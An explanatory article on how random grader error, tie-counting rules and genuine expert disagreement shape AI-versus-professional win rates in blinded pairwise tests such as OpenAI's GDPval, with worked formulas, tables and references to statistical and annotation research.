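# Grader noise and near-parity win rates in comparisons of AI with human experts

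## How AI work is compared with expert work, and what 50 percent means

Much professional work, such as legal memos and slide decks, can be better or worse but can't be marked right or wrong against an answer key. Researchers therefore often test AI systems on such work with blinded pairwise comparisons. An expert in the field sees two unlabeled deliverables for the same task, one from the AI system and one from a human professional, and says which is better or calls a tie. The AI system's win rate is the share of comparisons that the experts award to it. Random error in the experts' verdicts, called grader noise, pulls the win rate toward 50 percent whichever side is better. This is one reason a win rate of 50 percent can mislead readers, who usually take it to mean that the AI system has drawn level with the professional.

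A win rate also needs a rule for ties. Counting ties as successes for the AI system gives the win-or-tie rate, while counting only its wins gives the rate of clear wins. If each tie counts as half a win, the two sides' scores add up to 100 percent, so when the AI system scores 60 percent, the professional scores 40 percent. The two sides' win-or-tie rates can add up to more than 100 percent. If each side wins 30 percent of comparisons and the other 40 percent are ties, both have a win-or-tie rate of 70 percent.

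Parity means a true win rate of 50 percent, with ties counted as half. The true win rate, p, is what most readers want to know, and it is the share of comparisons in which the reference verdict favours the AI system. The reference verdict is the one the testers would treat as correct for a given pair, such as the majority view of a large expert panel or the conclusion of a far more careful review. Testers publish the observed win rate, w, which is the share of comparisons that the actual graders award to the AI system.

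### GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes OpenAI's test of the same name, which evaluates AI systems on professional tasks. The researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector that contributes more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. This gave nine sectors and 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and order clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable produced by a human expert.

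Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce one request from a private golf club in Hawaii on a 2026 conference poster. The concierge has to turn two Word documents, one of instructions and one of screenshots, into a branded PDF that shows colleagues how to enter a reservation. Two competent people could produce quite different PDFs, and both could be fine.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI made 220 of them public, five per occupation, and the paper's comparisons with experts use those 220. The paper covers seven models. For the main plots, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The same human deliverable is used in all nine comparisons for a task, so each model's 1,980 comparisons involve only 220 human deliverables.

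The grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average time for a professional to do one of the public tasks at 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages for the occupation. A grader needed 109 minutes on average, worth $86. At that pace, grading a single model would take about 3,600 hours of expert time and cost about $170,000. The real total was probably lower, because the 109-minute average covers only the first time each grader saw a task, and graders could rank more than two deliverables in one sitting. Even so, the cost largely explains why each attempt got only three graders.

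The researchers acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. They removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok, so an attentive grader could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a machine.

### The results, and what each figure counts

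The paper's table of speed and cost gives a "win rate" of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, 29.1 percent for o4-mini, 35.2 percent for o3 and 39.0 percent for GPT-5. The paper defines this as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human one, which should exclude ties. OpenAI's later figures suggest that ties are included. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) lists GPT-5 with 35.5 percent clear wins and 38.8 percent wins or ties. The difference is small, but 39.0 is much nearer the second figure.

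The strongest model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. Graders preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4 percent, and counting each tie as half a win could only lower the model's score. The researchers described the best models as beginning to approach parity. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks", and the later conference version corrected this to "just under half". The error was small, but it put the result on the wrong side of 50 percent, the level readers are likely to take as parity.

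By December the choice of tie rule had become important. OpenAI gave three figures for each model: wins or ties, clear wins, and a figure with "no ties". The shares of ties and losses below are calculated from these by subtraction, and the half-tie column is the average of the clear-wins and wins-or-ties figures.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Ties as half | OpenAI's "no ties" figure |
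|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won 49.8 percent of its comparisons with professionals, tied 21.1 percent and lost 29.1 percent. Graders therefore preferred the model's work far more often than the professional's. A reader given only the share of clear wins might think the model had just reached parity, while the 70.9 percent for wins plus ties might lead a reader to overrate its lead. At that tie rate, two evenly matched sides would each have about 39 percent clear wins and about 61 percent wins plus ties, so 50 percent marks parity on neither measure. The GDPval poster nonetheless uses the phrase "50% parity line" beside a top score of roughly 74 percent wins plus ties.

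The label "no ties" suggests that graders had to pick a side. If so, the comparisons that would otherwise have been ties split almost evenly, since the figures are within a percentage point of the half-tie column. This gives some support to counting a tie as half a win. Anyone quoting a GDPval score should check which column it came from. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, for example, charts the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties in a menu.

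OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9 percent wins or ties for GPT-5.5. In the same table, GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent. OpenAI did not separate wins from ties. GPT-5.5 would be level with the professionals only if it won as often as it lost, 15.1 percent of the time, and tied about 70 percent of the time. No tie share in the December figures comes close to that, so on their face the grades put GPT-5.5 well ahead. OpenAI credited the December results to expert human judges but did not identify the graders in the April announcement.

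OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published at the model's launch in July, lists a score on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead of a win-or-tie rate against experts. The table of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes neither a GDPval-AA score nor a GDPval win-or-tie rate.

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks, but it compares AI models with each other, and AI models do the grading. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each comparison goes to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Ties count as half a win for each side. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, in which equal ratings predict an even match and, on the usual scale, a 400-point lead predicts ten wins for every loss. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA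 v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of 25 to 27 points either way. A nine-point lead predicts winning about 51 percent of matches. That would be near parity between two AI models, but it doesn't measure whether either one matches a human expert.

An earlier version of GDPval-AA did have a human reference point. The wiki systems-analysis.ru, in *GDPval-AA v2*, gives the experts' deliverables a rating of roughly 1000 in the June 2026 version. If that is right, the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed at 962 in OpenAI's July table, fell slightly short of the experts. Yet in OpenAI's April table, Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3 percent of comparisons with them. The two tests differed in their graders, in how they counted ties and possibly in the software around the model, so it is hard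 to say which of these produced the gap. A wiki is also weak evidence for the reference point. Still, it seems quite possible for one model to score below parity in one test and above it in another on the same tasks.

### Three ways to reach 50 percent

Suppose an AI system and a group of professionals complete the same 100 tasks, a grader must pick a winner for each task, and the AI system wins 50. At least three different situations could produce this score.

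The AI system's deliverables and the professional's might be equally good on every task. The grader would then have no difference in quality to judge by and would pick more or less at random, so each side would win about half the comparisons. An employer who knew this could choose between the AI system and the professional on price alone.

A score of 50 percent can also mean that each side is clearly better on half the tasks. For example, the AI system might write better summaries while the professional builds better financial models. The score would be 50 percent even if the grader judged every comparison correctly. An employer should not be indifferent in this case, because giving each task to whichever side does it better would produce better work than using either one for everything.

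Or the graders might be guessing, perhaps because they lack the time or expertise to tell good work from bad, or because the differences are in a spreadsheet formula that nobody opened. The AI system could then be worse on 95 of the 100 tasks, or better on 95, and the expected score would still be 50, so the employer would learn nothing about the AI system from the result.

A second, independent grader helps to separate these cases, though only partly:

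| What is true | Expected wins for the AI system | How often two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality on every task | 50 of 100 | About half the time |
| Each side clearly better on half the tasks | 50 of 100 | Every time |
| Graders guess | 50 of 100 | About half the time |

Agreement among graders identifies cases where each side has its own strengths. It cannot distinguish equal work from work the graders are unable to judge, because the verdicts are random in both cases. Allowing ties may help, since a careful grader will call two equal memos a tie, but a grader who cannot judge the memos may also call a tie. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the work more closely than the graders did, which is the purpose of a reference verdict.

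Real results mix all three cases. GDPval's graders agreed with one another about 71 percent of the time, which fits none of the cases on its own. The models' performance also varied by type of task. Patwardhan and colleagues found low win rates for every model in some occupations and near-parity for several models in others. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. So even with perfect graders, a score near 50 percent on GDPval would be an average over work that the model does well and work that it does badly, and would not describe a typical task.

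### Noise, bias and difference of opinion

Graders can disagree with each other, or with the reference verdict, for different reasons. Suppose an AI system and a lawyer each write a memo on whether a company may end a supply contract early. The AI system's memo is two pages long and opens with the answer. The lawyer's memo is nine pages long and covers a notice clause that the AI system missed. A panel of senior lawyers, given a full day, judges the lawyer's memo better, and the testers use this as the reference verdict.

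Grader noise is random error, relative to the reference verdict, that favours neither side. For example, a hurried grader might pick the AI system's memo without noticing that it is missing a clause, but would have been just as likely to overlook a gap in the lawyer's memo.

Grader bias is error that favours one side more often than the other. For example, a grader might recognise the AI system's phrasing and mark its memos down for it, or might be won over by tidy formatting, which AI systems produce more reliably than lawyers do.

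A legitimate difference of opinion is a disagreement that would remain after careful review. For example, two law partners comparing a short memo with a long one might both notice a missing clause and still disagree. One prefers the short memo because her clients want an answer they can act on, and the other prefers the long one because his clients end up in court.

Noise, shared bias and real disagreement among graders call for different remedies. Adding more graders to the same pair of memos will tend to average out the noise, but it won't reduce a bias that the graders share. If the partners' disagreement is typical of the profession, a larger panel will measure how lawyers divide on the question, without showing that either group has made a mistake.

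## Why random errors pull a win rate toward 50 percent

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the reference verdict favors the AI system on 30 and the professional on 70. The grader gets one verdict in five backwards, regardless of who should win. The AI system therefore keeps 24 of its 30 wins and loses 6, but gains 14 of the professional's 70. It finishes with 24 + 14 = 38 wins, 8 more than it should have.

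The AI system gains only because the professional deserves more wins and so loses more of them to random errors, not because the grader favors the AI system. If each side deserved 50 wins, the grader would wrongly give 10 of each side's wins to the other, and the AI system's win rate would stay at 50 percent.

### A fixed flip rate

The general formula needs only the true win rate, p, and the flip rate, e, which is the probability that a grader's verdict is the reverse of the reference verdict. The AI system can win a comparison in two ways. Either it deserves to win (probability p) and the grader gets the verdict right (probability 1 − e), or it deserves to lose (probability 1 − p) and the grader flips the verdict (probability e). Adding the two gives the observed win rate, w:

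w = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in p gives

w = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides leaves e − 1/2 at the end, which is the same as −(1 − 2e)/2. Both terms on the right now contain 1 − 2e, so

w = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Noise multiplies the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent, p − 1/2, by the attenuation factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 0.2, the factor is 0.6. A true win rate of 30 percent is 20 points below parity, so the observed rate is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points below, or 38 percent. A true win rate of 10 percent is 40 points below parity, so the observed rate is 24 points below, or 26 percent.

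*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general formula for AI judges. The formula allows a judge's accuracy to depend on which side deserves to win, so the judge can be biased as well as noisy. If the accuracy is 1 − e in both cases, the formula becomes the one above.

| True win rate | Observed, e = 0.1 | Observed, e = 0.2 | Observed, e = 0.3 |
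|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |

A flip rate of 0.2 is roughly consistent with GDPval's agreement figures. Two graders who each independently flipped a fifth of their verdicts would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), close to the 71 percent among GDPval's graders. On average, such a grader produces the same win rate as one who judges 60 percent of comparisons perfectly and tosses a coin for the other 40 percent.

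### Leads, trends and the date of parity

When e is below one half, the attenuation factor is positive, so noise cannot turn an expected lead into an expected deficit. At one half, the expected observed win rate is 50 percent whatever the true rate. Above one half, expected leads and deficits swap, but this would require graders to be wrong more than half the time.

Medical statisticians studied the same problem decades ago, but with mistaken diagnoses instead of mistaken verdicts. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), the biostatistician Irwin Bross examined how such mistakes affect the usual significance tests, which assume that every patient is classified correctly. He showed that the mistakes can badly distort estimates based on proportions, and he studied how they make real differences harder to detect.

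Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), considered surveys that compare the rate of a disease in two groups when some sick people are recorded as healthy and some healthy people as sick. If both groups have the same error rates, the apparent difference between them is the true difference multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If both error rates are 10 percent, the apparent difference is a fifth smaller than the true one. The group with more disease still has the higher apparent rate if both error rates are below 50 percent. They added that this holds for the people in the survey, and that chance in sampling can still make an observed difference larger than the true one.

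Gullen and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because a researcher who ignores the errors will understate a difference and not exaggerate it. That is reassuring for someone who wants to show that professionals are better than an AI system, or the reverse, but not for someone who wants to show that the two are equal. Careless grading makes any gap look smaller, so the worse the graders are, the easier it is to find near parity.

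Adding tasks narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the pull toward 50 percent. If the true win rate is 30 percent and the flip rate is 0.2, a test with one grade on each of 220 tasks will give a result around 38 percent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. With 22,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, but the result is still around 38 percent.

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the equivalent problem for correlations in 1904. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, such as pupils' marks in spelling and arithmetic. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that random errors in the marks spread out the marks in each subject but leave the average product of the two subjects' deviations from the mean unchanged. The correlation is that average product divided by the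 spreads, so it shrinks. Yule warned that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" this shrinkage. Spearman's remedy was to measure everything twice, because the disagreement between repeated measurements shows how large the errors are. Having a second grader judge the same pair of deliverables likewise shows how large the grading errors are.

Noise also makes progress look slower. Suppose AI's true win rate rises by 20 points a year, from 10 percent to 90 percent over four years. With a flip rate of 0.2, the observed rate would rise by only 12 points a year, from 26 percent to 38, 50, 62 and 74 percent. AI would appear to start 24 points below parity instead of 40. Both rates reach 50 percent after two years, so noise doesn't change when AI reaches parity.

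Those two mistakes cancel out in a forecast of parity, since closing a gap of 24 points at 12 points a year takes two years, as does closing 40 points at 20 a year. But they don't cancel out for other milestones. In this example, the observed rate reaches 40 percent four months before the true rate does, and 60 percent four months after. The observed rate can never exceed 80 percent, however good AI becomes.

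Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's frontier models on GDPval rose roughly linearly over time. If graders flipped a fifth of verdicts at random, the true rise would be steeper. The 9.9-point gain from o4-mini to GPT-5, for instance, would correspond to a true gain of about 16.5 points. The 2026 results put AI ahead, so random errors in those grades would have lowered its win rate instead of raising it, making its lead look smaller than it was.

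### When graders struggle with close calls

A fixed flip rate of 0.2 can't be right for every model in GDPval. Even an AI system that never deserved to win would then score 20 percent, because graders would wrongly give it a fifth of the professionals' wins. GPT-4o scored only 12.5 percent, so if the errors were random, graders must have flipped fewer than one in eight verdicts on its work. If they had been that accurate on every model, they would have agreed with each other at least 78 percent of the time, but they agreed less often than that. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models, whose work graders could more easily tell apart from the professionals'.

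We would expect this if most errors happen on close calls. Hardly anyone prefers a spreadsheet that won't open, but a competent grader may well pick the wrong one of two decent memos. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, first gave each annotator a fixed "probability of flipping", then extended their method to let it vary with the pair. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) makes a similar change in its simulations of people judging media bias, replacing the fixed 10 percent error rate of earlier simulations with one that depends on how far apart the two texts are.

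The clearest measurements come from AI judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's accuracy rose from 66.3 percent on pairs with a small difference in quality to 94.1 percent on pairs with a large one. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had several AI judges compare pairs of school texts that teachers had already rated for how easy they were to understand. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times in 96 percent of the pairs that were furthest apart, but in only 66 percent of the closest pairs. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and human experts may behave differently, although Brocai and Becker cite earlier work in which people also disagreed most on close pairs.

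In a quality-gap model, let d be the quality of the AI system's deliverable minus the quality of the professional's on a given task. Suppose d follows a normal distribution across tasks, with mean m and standard deviation t. If the AI system is usually worse, m is negative. The grader sees d plus a random error, which also follows a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The grader picks the AI system whenever this sum is above zero.

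The model's formulas use the standard function Φ (capital phi). Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent and Φ(−1) is about 16 percent.

The AI system deserves to win when d is above zero. The share of a normal distribution that lies above zero depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is from zero, so the true win rate is

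p = Φ(m/t)

The grader's errors average out to zero, so the perceived difference still has mean m. Its spread is wider, however. The variances of independent quantities add, and the standard deviation becomes the square root of t² + s². The observed win rate is therefore

w = Φ(m/√(t² + s²))

Since √(t² + s²) is larger than t, the number inside the brackets moves closer to zero and w moves closer to 50 percent. The number's sign doesn't change, so the same side still leads. When m is zero, both rates are exactly 50 percent, so the date of parity doesn't change in this model.

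Suppose grader error is 1.4 times as large as the spread of real quality differences. A true win rate of 30 percent means that m/t is about −0.52. Dividing by √(1 + 1.4²), which is about 1.72, gives −0.30, and Φ of that is 38 percent. This is the same observed rate as with a fixed flip rate of 0.2, which makes it easy to see where the two models part ways:

| True win rate | Observed, fixed flip rate of 0.2 | Observed, quality-gap model with s = 1.4t |
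|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 44% |
| 30% | 38% | 38% |
| 20% | 32% | 31% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 5% | 23% | 17% |
| 1% | 21% | 9% |

The choice of error model matters little for win rates between 30 and 70 percent, but a great deal when one side is far ahead. An observed win rate of 17 percent would be impossible with a fixed flip rate of 0.2, but in the quality-gap model it corresponds to a true rate of about 5 percent.

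The observed win rate depends on which pairs graders misjudge, as well as on how many mistakes they make. At a true win rate of 10 percent, graders get about 20 percent of verdicts wrong in both columns, yet the observed rate is 26 percent in one and 23 percent in the other. In the quality-gap model, many of the mistakes fall on very close pairs, where the AI system deserves to win nearly as often as the professional does, so they mostly cancel out. Mistakes on clearer pairs raise the AI system's observed win rate because the professional usually deserves to win those.

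In related work on rankings, Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60 percent of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more mistakes a judge made on pairs that were far apart, the worse the ranking it produced. A single agreement rate therefore can't show how much damage the errors have done.

Under the quality-gap model, noise makes progress look slower in the middle of the range but faster at very low win rates. If an AI system's true win rate improved from 1 to 10 percent, its observed rate would rise from 9 to 23 percent. Forecasts based on observed rates can also be slightly wrong. If the true rate rose from 10 to 30 percent in a year and kept rising at that pace, AI would reach parity a year later. Extrapolating from the observed rates of 23 and 38 percent would predict parity about two months too soon.

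### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The idea behind the quality-gap model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples several times won't always give the same answer. He concluded that each sample produces a fluctuating perception, and he defined a psychological scale on which the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The more often people prefer one sample to another, the further apart the two are on that scale.

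In the simplest version of the law, every sample's perceived quality fluctuates by the same amount. If 84 percent of verdicts favour one sample, the perceived difference averages one standard deviation above zero. Each difference combines two fluctuating perceptions, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single perception. The samples are therefore 1.41 of Thurstone's units apart. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he described the law as relating psychological separation to "the probability of correct discrimination on any single occasion". In the quality-gap model, a grader comparing one pair of deliverables picks the AI system's with probability Φ(d/s), and the formula for w averages that probability over tasks with different values of d.

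Thurstone first stated the law for one observer who judges each pair many times and may not answer "equal". He thought it could usually extend to a group, provided the group wasn't split by prejudices for or against particular features of the samples. A panel of lawyers would fail that condition if half wanted short memos and half wanted long ones.

Thurstone also noticed that an observer in a generous mood may overrate both samples. Such errors tend to cancel out in a comparison. Showing graders the two deliverables together therefore has an advantage, because a grader who is harsh about everything can still pick the better one. He thought the opposite could also happen, when seeing one very good sample makes the other look worse than it would on its own.

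The normal distribution isn't essential. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that a similar bell-shaped distribution, the logistic, leads to the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers often use to rank AI systems from pairwise comparisons. Both versions fit the paper's broader assumption that annotators judge correctly more often as the difference in quality grows.

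### Guessing when ties are allowed

Random errors pull the score toward 50 percent only if each tie counts as half a win. The win-or-tie rate has a different resting point. Suppose graders call a share T of comparisons ties and toss a coin for the rest. The AI system wins half of what remains, (1 − T)/2. Adding the ties gives a win-or-tie rate of

(1 − T)/2 + T = (1 + T)/2

If graders guess at random and call 20 percent of comparisons ties, the AI system gets 40 percent wins and 20 percent ties. Its win-or-tie rate of 60 percent would make it look well ahead. Counting each tie as half a win gives 40 + 10 = 50 percent, the correct rate for random guessing.

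A tie share of 20 percent is realistic. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint files, people had a clear preference in 2,990 of 4,270 comparisons. If the remaining 30 percent were ties, guessing would produce a win-or-tie rate of 65 percent.

The score that pure guessing would give also changes with the share of ties, which can distort a trend. On GDPval, ties were far more common for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5, so this score rose from about 52 to about 61 percent. The win-or-tie rate increased by 32 points between the two models, but about 9 of those points came from counting ties as full wins. If each tie counts as half a win, the increase is 23 points, which is still large.

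Noise can push a win-or-tie rate over 50 percent when the AI system is well behind. Suppose the AI system should win 25 of 100 comparisons, tie 20 and lose 55, for a true win-or-tie rate of 45 percent. If graders recognise every tie but flip a fifth of the other verdicts, the AI system loses 5 of the wins it should have had and gains 11 that should have gone to the professional. It then has 31 wins and 20 ties, a win-or-tie rate of 51 percent. If ties count as half, its score rises from 35 to 41 percent, which is too high but still below 50. The rule that noise never changes which side leads or moves the date of parity therefore doesn't hold when a win-or-tie rate is compared with 50 percent.

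Researchers still use the win-or-tie rate to measure success. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, partly by running them on GDPval tasks. An AI system is credited with a task's full dollar value if an AI judge rates its work as a win or tie against the expert's, and with nothing if the judge rates it as a loss. The paper describes this as a conservative choice about partial credit because near misses earn nothing, although ties earn full credit. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts on whether the AI system had lost in 23 of 32 comparisons, so its verdicts probably include a fair number of errors. A judge that called 20 percent of comparisons ties and picked the winner of the rest at random would credit the AI system with about 60 percent of the value of an average set of tasks.

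## When disagreement among experts is not error

The noise formula counts every departure from the reference verdict as a mistake. A critic might reply that much professional work, such as a memo or a slide deck, has no quality beyond how much qualified experts prefer it. An expert who picks the AI system's memo would then be reporting a preference, which can't be wrong. If the testers also recruit graders at random from the profession, the AI system's win rate is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen expert prefers its work. Disagreement among graders makes this estimate less precise in a small test but doesn't bias it toward 50 percent, so a win rate of 40 percent would need no correction.

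A grader's verdict doesn't always reflect a preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study people who choose between pairs of chatbot answers to help train AI models. They accept that these pairs have no true label, so nobody can say for certain that a given choice is mistaken. But in their model, annotators choose by preference only on the pairs they judge carefully and at random on the rest. If 60 percent of experts prefer a professional's memo to an AI system's, and graders choose at random a fifth of the time, the AI system wins 42 percent of verdicts (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50) instead of 40. Careless grading therefore moves a win rate toward 50 percent even if quality is purely a matter of preference.

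Whether quality is only a matter of preference depends on the work. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, built AI systems that help lawyers practise by asking the kind of questions a US Supreme Court justice might ask. No single question is correct at a given moment, so the critic's premise seems reasonable there. It seems wrong for a tax return, because the total can be wrong even if every accountant likes the return. GDPval probably contains both kinds of work, since Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders often considered style and aesthetics as well as correctness.

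### Preference share and consensus share

The critic and the person correcting for noise may want to measure different things. One is the preference share, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert picks the AI system's deliverable, averaged over tasks. The other is the consensus share, which is the fraction of tasks on which most experts would pick it.

Suppose 60 percent of experts prefer the human's work on every one of 100 tasks. The preference share is 40 percent and the consensus share is 0 percent. A test with one random grader per task would give the AI system about 40 wins, but a vote of the whole profession on each task would give it none. If the testers treat the majority's view as the reference verdict, the true win rate is zero, the flip rate is 0.4, and the noise formula gives an observed win rate of 40 percent. That figure could come from careless graders or from careful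 experts, a minority of whom have a settled preference for the AI's work.

The same preference share is compatible with very different consensus shares:

| Experts' preferences over 100 tasks | Preference share | Consensus share | How often two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% prefer the AI system's work on every task | 40% | 0% | 52% |
| All prefer the AI system's work on 40 tasks and the human's on 60 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
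| 60% prefer the AI system's work on 60 tasks, and 10% prefer it on the other 40 | 40% | 60% | 64% |

In the last row, the AI system is behind on preference share but ahead on consensus share, because it wins narrowly on most tasks and loses badly on the rest. Noise with a single flip rate can't change which side leads, but here the dissenting minority is much larger on the tasks where the majority favours the AI system. The noise formula would give the wrong answer in this case, because it would move the 40 percent preference share further below parity.

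GDPval's published win rates average individual verdicts, so they estimate the share of experts who prefer the AI's work, plus any error from careless grading. If experts had split 60 to 40 on every task, two graders would have agreed about 52 percent of the time. GDPval's graders agreed about 71 percent of the time, which suggests that experts did not split that way on every task.

### A tax return, two marketing plans and a change of mind

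Suppose an AI system prepares a tax return with a wrong total, and three in ten graders miss the error and prefer the return for its neat layout. The AI system then wins 30 percent of the verdicts. That figure should be corrected, because those graders would presumably change their verdicts if a colleague pointed out the error. Even someone who equates quality with expert preference should accept this, unless they also want to count preferences that experts formed without noticing an error.

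Suppose two marketing plans are both sound. One spends the budget on a single bold campaign, and the other tests many small advertisements first. Sixty percent of marketing directors prefer the cautious plan, and they still do after hearing the case for the bold one. The 60–40 split should not be corrected to a clear win for the cautious plan, because that would hide the 40 percent of directors who prefer the bold one.

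In the third example, a grader picks the AI system's memo on Monday and the lawyer's a week later, though neither memo has changed. This one reversal isn't enough to tell why her verdict changed. If she was tired on Monday and skipped a page, her first verdict is noise, and correcting it is justified on either view of quality. But she may find the memos about equally good. Her two verdicts would then amount to a tie, and a correction in favor of one side would record a preference she doesn't have. Or she may have learned something during the week that makes her second verdict the better one.

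### What repeat grading can show

If graders disagree with each other but give the same verdicts when they see the same pair again, they probably have different standards. If they often reverse their own verdicts, much of the disagreement is unstable.

In *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 paid online annotators label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. The annotators disagreed with one another on 33.3 percent of labels and with themselves on 25.8 percent. Stable differences between people can explain only the 7.5-point gap, which is less than a quarter of the disagreement between annotators. The researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and the annotators were not professionals judging work in their own field, so the proportion could be quite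 different for GDPval.

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, their second reading matched their first only 53 percent of the time.

However, an annotator may reverse a label because the text is ambiguous or because they aren't paying attention, and the agreement rates look much the same either way. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to separate subjective texts from ambiguous ones by measuring how often annotators agreed with each other and with themselves. As a check, two researchers classified the texts by hand, but they struggled to agree with each other, and their final labels did not explain the agreement rates.

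The direction in which annotators change their labels gives some evidence of whether the changes are random error. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators kept 61 and 67 of their 80 labels on hidden repeats. One of them switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times. Random error would produce a similar balance, though seven changes are very few.

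Repeats are also more practical than checking each grader against a senior expert, who may simply have different tastes. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 choices to tell a careful annotator from a careless one with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions.

### Written reasons and discussion

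Written reasons can show whether two graders noticed the same things. If one grader mentions a wrong total and the other praises the layout, the second has probably missed the error. If both mention that a memo is short but only one likes that, they differ in taste. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications, which Patwardhan and colleagues sorted by reason. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Two graders can usually reread the request to settle whether a model ignored an instruction, but a disagreement about formatting may be a matter of taste.

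*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed an existing dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators assessed the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. In the simplest models, a typical answer had about an 18 percent chance of departing from the consensus, but only about a 7 percent chance of being later rejected by the annotator who gave it. So annotators seem to have stood by many answers that a majority vote would count as errors. With only four annotators, the 7 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 21 percent. Annotators may also have recognised and defended their own reasoning.

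*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines the same dataset and finds that annotators have lasting habits. For example, one annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. These habits are not random, but they might reflect considered views or quirks.

Reasons are less useful if graders write them long afterward. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues asked nine experts who had scored business proposals to describe their criteria. The researchers then adjusted a small AI model to imitate each expert. Adding the stated criteria to the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The model may have been poor at using the criteria, but the researchers also suspect that some experts were rationalising, since they described their criteria after scoring.

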